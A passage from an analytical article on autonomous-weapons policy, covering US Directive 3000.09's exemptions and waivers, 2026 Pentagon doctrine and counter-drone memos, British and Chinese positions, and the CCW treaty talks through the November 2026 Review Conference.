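| "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | A person could not approve every shot in time | No number of seconds or attackers |
| "Static defense of installations with personnel" | Lives are at risk, and the surroundings stay much the same | The installation may be next to a town |
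| "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" | A ship's crew may die if the gun waits | A ship moves into new surroundings |

Prior authorisation is easiest to defend when all these conditions are met. The 2012 version was narrower. It allowed only onboard defence for crewed platforms and explicitly prohibited "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version covers an installation's networked defence even when the weapon "is not co-located with the installation".

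Remote supervision suits a base whose launchers are spread over many kilometres, but it weakens the reason for requiring the defence to be local. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save the base if an enemy jams the link just before a missile attack, but it also means that a weapon designed to be supervised may fire without supervision. The directive's rule about breaking off an engagement helps only if the weapon can detect that something has gone wrong.

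The other exemption, new in 2023, covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". It doesn't mention local defence or time-critical attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies, meets tanks and fights them with an automatic cannon; the tanks count as materiel even though they have people inside.

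An uncrewed vehicle may need automatic protection because it has no crew aboard to defend it. But without a crew, the best reason for firing without approval, that people will die if firing is delayed, does not apply. It is hard to see why the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles should have fewer conditions than the exemption for protecting a ship's crew.

### The waiver

In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary may waive the senior review. The 2012 text allowed the policy and acquisition chiefs "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to request a waiver, which might have meant that they had to do so jointly. The 2023 text uses "or", so any one of them can request it. Neither version limits how long a waiver lasts.

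The 2012 version of the directive stated that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review, and the 2023 version omits this. The change probably matters less than it appears to, because the waiver covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires it, while another part of the directive separately requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. A waiver does remove the senior officials' check that the lawyers have finished, which could be worth having in a hurried wartime programme.

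### What Human Rights Watch objected to

Human Rights Watch judged the 2023 directive inadequate, mainly because it prohibits nothing. A weapon that selects people as targets can go ahead if senior officials approve it or waive the review. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the police, border guards, or the CIA, which has used armed drones for years.

Several of the group's complaints concerned wording, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered some of them at a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023. The group thought the new text might weaken the obligations for systems by replacing "shall" with "will". The official said the department's style guide required the change, and the guide does tell writers not to use "shall".

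A more serious complaint was about the definition of "unintended engagement", the kind of failure that the directive tries to prevent. The old definition referred to force that damaged unintended targets, and the new one refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording left out harm to civilians near a legitimate target. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The text partly supports him, because it also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

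The group has a stronger argument about the word "control", which the revision deleted in several places. One deletion removed an instruction for designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official said "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The two do differ, because a supervisor whose stop button has failed still has his judgement but can no longer act on it.

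The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 says its measures will provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected, whereas the 2012 version said they would "ensure" it. Human Rights Watch called the new phrase weaker. It is also more realistic, because confirming a low error rate takes many trials, but the department should specify how much confidence is sufficient.

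Human Rights Watch's main complaint is that the directive bans no particular weapon, which Michael Horowitz had already told reporters. According to Breaking Defense, he also called the revision "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive requires two reviews. The Pentagon holds that careful testing and existing law are enough, while Human Rights Watch wants some weapons banned however well they perform.

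Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. By September 2023 the Pentagon would no longer say whether any had, telling DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Every American weapon until 2019 may have been exempt, or officials may have waived the review, and the two explanations would reflect very differently on the policy.

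### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document in June, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A new chapter on the future states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

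The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future operations. But moving people from initiating actions to monitoring them replaces their approval with a veto, and the experience of Patriot crews showed that a veto can be a weak safeguard.

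In January, the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercive action against the company.

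On 5 June President Trump signed the memorandum that set the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then close their bases to American forces (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

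Nearly two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Congress could write the main requirements into law so that a defense secretary could not change them. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would write the human-judgement standard and the review process into law. Liang reports that it would also require supervision by operators, a way to stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A strict reading of the supervision requirement could rule out a drone that searches for targets beyond radio range, which the directive allows with senior approval. The House committee's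 version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

Applying these rules also takes staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive's senior review depends on this kind of monitoring. The Senate bill would also give more work to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to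 cut by two-thirds.

Demand for reviews will probably grow as the Pentagon sets up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

### Legal reviews in ten days

On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum to field defences against drones faster, after a series of incursions over American bases. ExecutiveGov reports that lawyers should now finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within about ten days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, need no extensive review.

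Ten days could be plenty of time for lawyers to review a net launcher or a jammer that another service has already tested. The period begins only when they receive the information, so the deadline shortens their review but not the trials. But for an automatic gun beside a town, the lawyers would need error rates, traffic figures and the proposed settings, and they would have to be willing to say so if the file was incomplete.

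Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of the effort. Approvals don't seem to require anything comparable. Delay can lead to deaths if drones are attacking a base, but an official who has to justify only refusals has a reason to approve doubtful cases.

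Services must also share their completed legal reviews. Reusing a review saves work when two bases want the same jammer for the same purpose. It is riskier for automatic fire, because a review for a desert base may be of little use at a base near an airport. Legal reviews need the condition that the memorandum sets for safety reviews: an earlier result is accepted only for the same system, configuration and use, and only if no material change creates a new risk.

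The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. A faster review may therefore get a gun to a base sooner without giving anyone new permission to fire it. The Department of War had changed those rules in December 2025, when it replaced about ten older memoranda on drones over the United States. Its fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, stresses the discretion of commanders on the ground.

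A corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, sends completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The earlier version had named a deputy general counsel. The change may be only administrative, but the adviser works for the task force, whose job is to field the weapons quickly.

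### Britain and China

Britain joined Additional Protocol I in 1998, so article 36 requires it to review new weapons, and military lawyers carry out the reviews. The government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. This is hard to test because the government has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon. For years its doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which excluded practically every existing machine. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a workable definition, but it did not.

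British policy accepts control through parameters set in advance, so it can allow a ship's automatic gun and perhaps a drone confined to a small area for a short time. Reports in June 2026 suggested that Britain might loosen the policy. Britain could not loosen it much without accepting wide parameters with no supervision or giving up its promise about fully autonomous weapons.

China, also a party to the protocol, has published little about how it reviews weapons. Its best-known statement is a 2022 paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

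If a weapon must have all five characteristics, as the paper appears to mean, almost nothing qualifies. A landmine has roughly the first four, but it does not learn. A drone that hunts people all day would fall outside the definition if it could be switched off. Using a weapon that kills indiscriminately is already unlawful, so China would give up very little by accepting a ban on this class. The best argument for a narrow ban is that the major military powers might agree on it more easily.

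China's paper treats weapons as acceptable only if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, the second requirement is stricter than American policy, since it would exclude any autonomous drone that operates without a radio link. But the paper is a diplomatic position and does not show what Chinese commanders may authorise.

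## The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

China wrote its 2022 paper for the talks on autonomous weapons that the parties to the CCW have held since 2014. These talks are the main international attempt to settle how much a person must decide before a weapon picks its own targets. The parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on their most detailed text so far, but it is not a treaty, and in November they put off deciding whether it should become one.

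### From expert meetings to an agreed text

Governments first held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A review conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Every government could accept the principles because they did not specify what a person must do before or during an attack.

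In its 2023 report, the group went a little further. It said that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and that they should limit an autonomous weapon's types of target, running time, area and scale of operation "when necessary". That phrase left each state to decide whether it needed any limits.

Later in 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Over the next three years the group held 30 days of formal meetings under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, who kept revising a single draft known as the rolling text.

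Support for using the draft as the basis for negotiations grew quickly. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By August 2026 more than 70 states were in support, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

The group adopted the elements late on Friday 4 September 2026, after the chair stopped the clock to keep the session from formally expiring. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called it a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical division. The day before the adoption, France had reminded delegates that the text "is not a treaty" and that they had no mandate to negotiate one, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

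### Who counts as choosing the target

The elements begin with a "characterisation" of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which commits governments to less than a "definition" would. The chair's June 2026 draft, which Sari (2026) quotes, covered weapons able to find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operating the system". The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS had much the same structure.

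This wording left a gap for pre-authorised weapons. Nearly every autonomous weapon needs somebody to enter a target profile, so a government could have argued that its drone was not autonomous because an officer had intervened by telling it to look for tanks. If other governments had accepted that argument, the characterisation would have covered almost no weapons.

A few hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, so it does not matter what a weapon's designers intended it for or what its primary function is. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

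He then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they have set only a category of targets, and the system determines which objects in that category to engage, the characterisation still covers the system.

Entering a target profile does not count as choosing the target. An officer who programs a drone to attack tanks has authorised an autonomous weapon, however carefully he wrote the profile. This is the right result, because he does not know which tanks the drone will find.

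No delegation challenged the explanation at that meeting, but it is still only the chair's account of a non-binding text. If the wording ends up in a treaty, lawyers could cite that account as part of the negotiating history, but a government could object that it never agreed to the explanation.

The distinction between a formation and a category of targets closely follows the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which probably made the text easier for the United States to accept. The distinction is difficult to apply when a formation scatters before the drones arrive. Under the chair's explanation, drones that then searched for similar tanks would be determining their own targets.

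The CCW text is broader than American policy in one respect, because it characterises a weapon by what it can do, while the Pentagon classifies a weapon by how it intends the weapon's modes to work. A drone that could carry out the whole attack alone therefore seems to be covered by the CCW text even if its operators always make the final decision. This helps outsiders, who can seldom check which mode a force used. But capability can be hard to check too, since a software update may add it quickly.

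The December and June drafts both described a combination of weapons and technological components rather than a single machine. That wording could cover software that assigns targets to many drones at once, which CSIS wanted the American definition to include. The ICRC (2026) called the July draft's characterisation "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it.

### What the elements prohibit

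According to the ICRC, the July draft had four paragraphs of prohibitions. The chair removed the last of them on 3 September. He said some delegations would not accept the word "shall", because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things, and Brazil expected future talks to return to the subject.

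Without a rule on manufacturing, a state can build and stockpile a weapon before anyone asks whether its use would be lawful. National legal reviews only partly address this problem.

The prohibitions that survived seem to add little to existing law. Turkey stated for the record that the word "must", in these and several other paragraphs, is "intended to reflect existing obligations", and that each state is bound only to the extent of its own obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the elements do not extend that treaty's rules to Turkey. It also denied that accepting the wording meant recognising the wording as customary law.

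Restating existing law can still be useful. The Red Cross told the group that international humanitarian law already requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons. If a drone is so unpredictable that no commander could do this, using it is already unlawful, and an agreed text makes that harder to deny. But governments can agree on the principle and still disagree about whether a particular drone complies with it.

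The elements do not ban autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36 had pointed out this omission a year earlier and thought states were unlikely to correct it soon.

### "Control and human judgement"

In 2025 delegations argued over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. By the last session the draft dealt with context in a separate paragraph, and the phrase had become "human judgement and control". The chair then proposed changing the order to "control and human judgement", and he used that wording when he presented the adopted report.

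The delegations spent hours debating the phrase "human judgment and control". According to a United Nations transcript (2026), Israel objected that treating the phrase as a single concept invites people to read it as requiring continuous human control of the weapon. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with international humanitarian law.

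Britain has a point, since a mechanical stop that prevents a ship's gun from firing towards the bridge is a control that no person operates during an engagement. But Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, and its concern is understandable. If "human" describes only "judgement", a government might claim that software provides the control and that the officer's judgement ended when he switched the weapon on.

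Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. The draft said that they could do so "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh worried that "indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural. "Indirectly" seems more important than the word order, because setting limits beforehand is an indirect form of control.

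The Red Cross agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does "not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system itself". Canada similarly thought that people could exercise control before or during an attack, depending on the situation.

Turkey said much the same shortly before the adoption. It declared that the references to control and human judgement do not create new legal standards and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also said that one of the measures of control does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection functions, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.

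Governments that disagree about a treaty largely agree that a person can exercise control beforehand, but they differ on how tight the limits must be and whether any are compulsory. Turkey's reading covers a ship's gun that protects its own crew, but it would also cover a drone that searches a district all day, as long as somebody had authorised the mission.

### Limits without numbers

The group discussed measures that would make this control more concrete, such as limits on the types of target and on how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates. None of them sets a numerical limit. The Red Cross pointed out that the draft had no maximum area or running time, and argued that states could not weaken the measures further without making them meaningless.

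The more important dispute was whether the measures are obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making essential safeguards optional. The Red Cross maintained that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures, although their details will vary. Canada replied that the measures are not existing obligations, and that states should choose among them according to the circumstances rather than having to apply them all.

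The Canadian view is defensible for some weapons, such as a torpedo that runs for three minutes and hardly needs a further limit on its operating time. But if all the measures are optional, a state could apply none of them to a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for days and still claim to have followed the text. A better rule would let a state omit a limit only if another limit already served the same purpose.

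Delegations also disagreed about whether the text should mention the number of engagements. Earlier drafts did, but the chair's draft for the final session did not, presumably because the word "scale" seemed to cover it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the Red Cross wanted it restored. "Scale" is vaguer. A commander can obey an order to stop after five engagements, and an investigator can check whether he did, but an order to keep an operation small is much harder to obey or check.

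The delegations also argued about whether people must be able to intervene once a weapon is running. One proposed amendment would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant control, which it said would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

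Singapore is right about a single engagement, but an air defence system may be switched on for hours and fire for only a few seconds. The crew can deactivate it during the rest of that time, for instance if an airliner strays into the area. The amendment would have been much harder to comply with for a drone beyond radio range, which nobody can deactivate remotely. A timer that switches the drone off would help, as it does with self-deactivating mines, but it could not respond to new information.

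The chair also dropped an earlier requirement that states ensure people understand a weapon. He replaced it with a requirement that the weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. This is more realistic, but a crew may then operate a system that it could have understood but does not. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was in roughly that position.

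### The text applied to a ship's gun

A naval gun like Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under the characterisation when it is in automatic mode, because the captain has set a class of targets, such as fast objects closing on the ship, and the gun determines which of them to engage. The chair indicated that any system with the stated capability is included, so the word "lethal" in the official term, "lethal autonomous weapon systems", does not exclude a gun that fires only at missiles with nobody on board.

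The gun probably remains in the category when the crew switches it to manual, because it can still select targets. Its status is less clear if the crew identifies six particular missiles and orders the gun to destroy only those, because people have determined the specific group but the gun could have selected targets itself. The chair told delegates to read the two parts of the paragraph consistently but did not give an example like this one.

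Being in the category makes the measures of control relevant to the gun but does not make the gun unlawful. A competent captain already takes most of these measures by limiting the gun's directions of fire, targets and running time, and by keeping a sailor beside the switch. The gun would probably satisfy even the stricter versions of the text that the Red Cross and Bangladesh wanted.

The elements contain no figures, so the same captain could leave the gun in automatic mode for a month beneath a busy air route without exceeding a numerical limit. The ordinary law on precautions and proportionality in attack restrains him instead. The elements may help his legal adviser by listing things to ask about, but they set no limit for the adviser to enforce.

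The elements also apply only to war. Panama and Bangladesh wanted the draft to refer to international law generally, which would include human rights law. Israel wanted it to mention only applicable IHL, because the broader phrase might bring in obligations from other bodies of law. The chair chose "international law applicable in armed conflict", borrowing from the convention's preamble. The text therefore does not cover an automatic gun that a government points at migrants on its border in peacetime, although human rights law is strictest in that situation.

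### What the Red Cross wants added

The ICRC considers the elements a starting point and has proposed two additions to any future treaty. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

An earlier version of the rolling text contained the second restriction, and the Red Cross asked the group to restore it. The Red Cross argued that other targets, such as bridges, are riskier because they may have become civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

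Armies increasingly use commercial equipment, including hobby drones that carry grenades and pickup trucks that carry machine guns. These are arguably military only because of how they are used. Read strictly, the restriction might therefore forbid a base from firing automatically at a swarm of converted hobby drones, which is one of the better reasons for having automatic fire. The delegations would have to address this problem, and could do so with an exception for uncrewed objects that are attacking, provided that it did not extend to trucks.

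The ban on targeting people would not affect the ship's gun, but it would stop a sentry gun from firing automatically at anyone who walks towards a fence. A government with few soldiers and a long border might object that it needs such guns to stop an infantry assault. It could still use them if a person approved each engagement, and an operator usually has more time to respond to people on foot than to missiles.

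### The case that existing law is enough

Russia has argued most openly against new rules. When the chair presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, the Russian delegate welcomed it but, according to a United Nations transcript, said he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia holds that IHL already applies fully and that human control is important, but that states should decide what form it takes. The delegate added that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that war does to civilians.

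Parts of this argument are sound. IHL applies to every weapon, including those not yet invented, and a detailed treaty may be out of date before it enters into force. A rule written for the drones of 2026 might also prohibit a safer design. For example, a general ban on weapons that select their own targets would prohibit one that would spare lives by recognising ambulances more reliably than a frightened soldier does.

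But existing law leaves important questions about pre-authorised weapons open. Lawyers still disagree, for instance, about whether an attack begins when a weapon is activated or at each engagement. If each state decides for itself what form human control takes, it can choose the interpretation of the law that suits its own weapons. Austria warned the same meeting about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law.

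A treaty could help with this without replacing the general rules. For example, it could require a commander to assess, before activating a weapon, every kind of engagement he can foresee. The objection that technology moves too fast is weaker against a rule about the commander's duties than against one about sensors.

Turkey holds an intermediate position. It joined the consensus but stated for the record that the group's work should not lead to a legally binding instrument or form the basis for one. It also said that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. This protects its arms industry, but without some access to the code or data, outsiders could hardly check whether a drone stays within its limits.

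China welcomed the report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's position a calculated ambiguity. China supports a binding instrument once conditions have matured, which lets it side with the majority without committing to a date.

### The General Assembly vote

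States that want a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. A second, in December 2024, arranged consultations in New York. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a stronger text. The text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents in voting against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

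The vote is strong evidence that most governments want negotiations, but weaker evidence that they want a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Halfway through the Review Conference three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted far fewer states behind a binding text. Some of the difference comes from UN members that are not parties to the CCW, but some governments probably voted for talks without deciding how they should end.

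### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. The experts had recommended that it endorse them and agree by consensus on how the work should continue. Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion alone would resolve nothing. UN secretary-general António Guterres asked the conference in a video message to "move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument", as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

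Governments arrived with very different ideas of how long the work should take and what it should produce.

| Proposal or decision | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | 25 days of negotiations | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| United States, October | Five years | A non-binding instrument |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, committee chair, 23 October | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
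| Conference decision, 21 November | Two years | An instrument whose legal nature remains open |

The seven states came from several regions and included Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Schialer's compromise extended the talks by a year but kept what the treaty's supporters most wanted, negotiations and a draft protocol. The CCW usually regulates weapons through protocols, and its parties last adopted one in 2003.

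The final mandate contained neither. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, saying that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "develop" an instrument, or to "elaborate" one, in the words of the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu. According to Anews, the group of experts will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

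This goes further than the open-ended discussion that the United States and Russia had preferred, because the group must now deliver a product by a set date. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, told reporters that the conference was "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

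Fihn's criticism seems fair about the most important decision. The governments that opposed a binding text in 2026 can oppose it again in 2028, and the consensus rule will still let any one of them block it. The main change may be in the evidence, since two more years of war will probably show how these weapons behave without human supervision.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could then write stricter rules without opponents' consent. But the United States, Russia, Israel and several other countries that make the weapons would almost certainly stay out. The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention also suggest that a strict treaty can lose members when war seems close.

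### What binds states now

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The elements of September 2026 are not legally binding, and the November mandate obliges the parties only to keep working on an instrument. The First Committee's resolution is a recommendation. Any protocol the CCW adopts in 2028 will bind only the states that accept it.

In an armed conflict, every state must already follow the customary rules on distinction, proportionality in attack and precautions. Parties to Additional Protocol I must also follow its more detailed rules and review their new weapons. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions bind the states that have joined them, and human rights law applies in peacetime. A captain who switches on an automatic gun in December 2026 must also obey his own country's orders and policies, which may set the only limits in hours or kilometres that apply to him.
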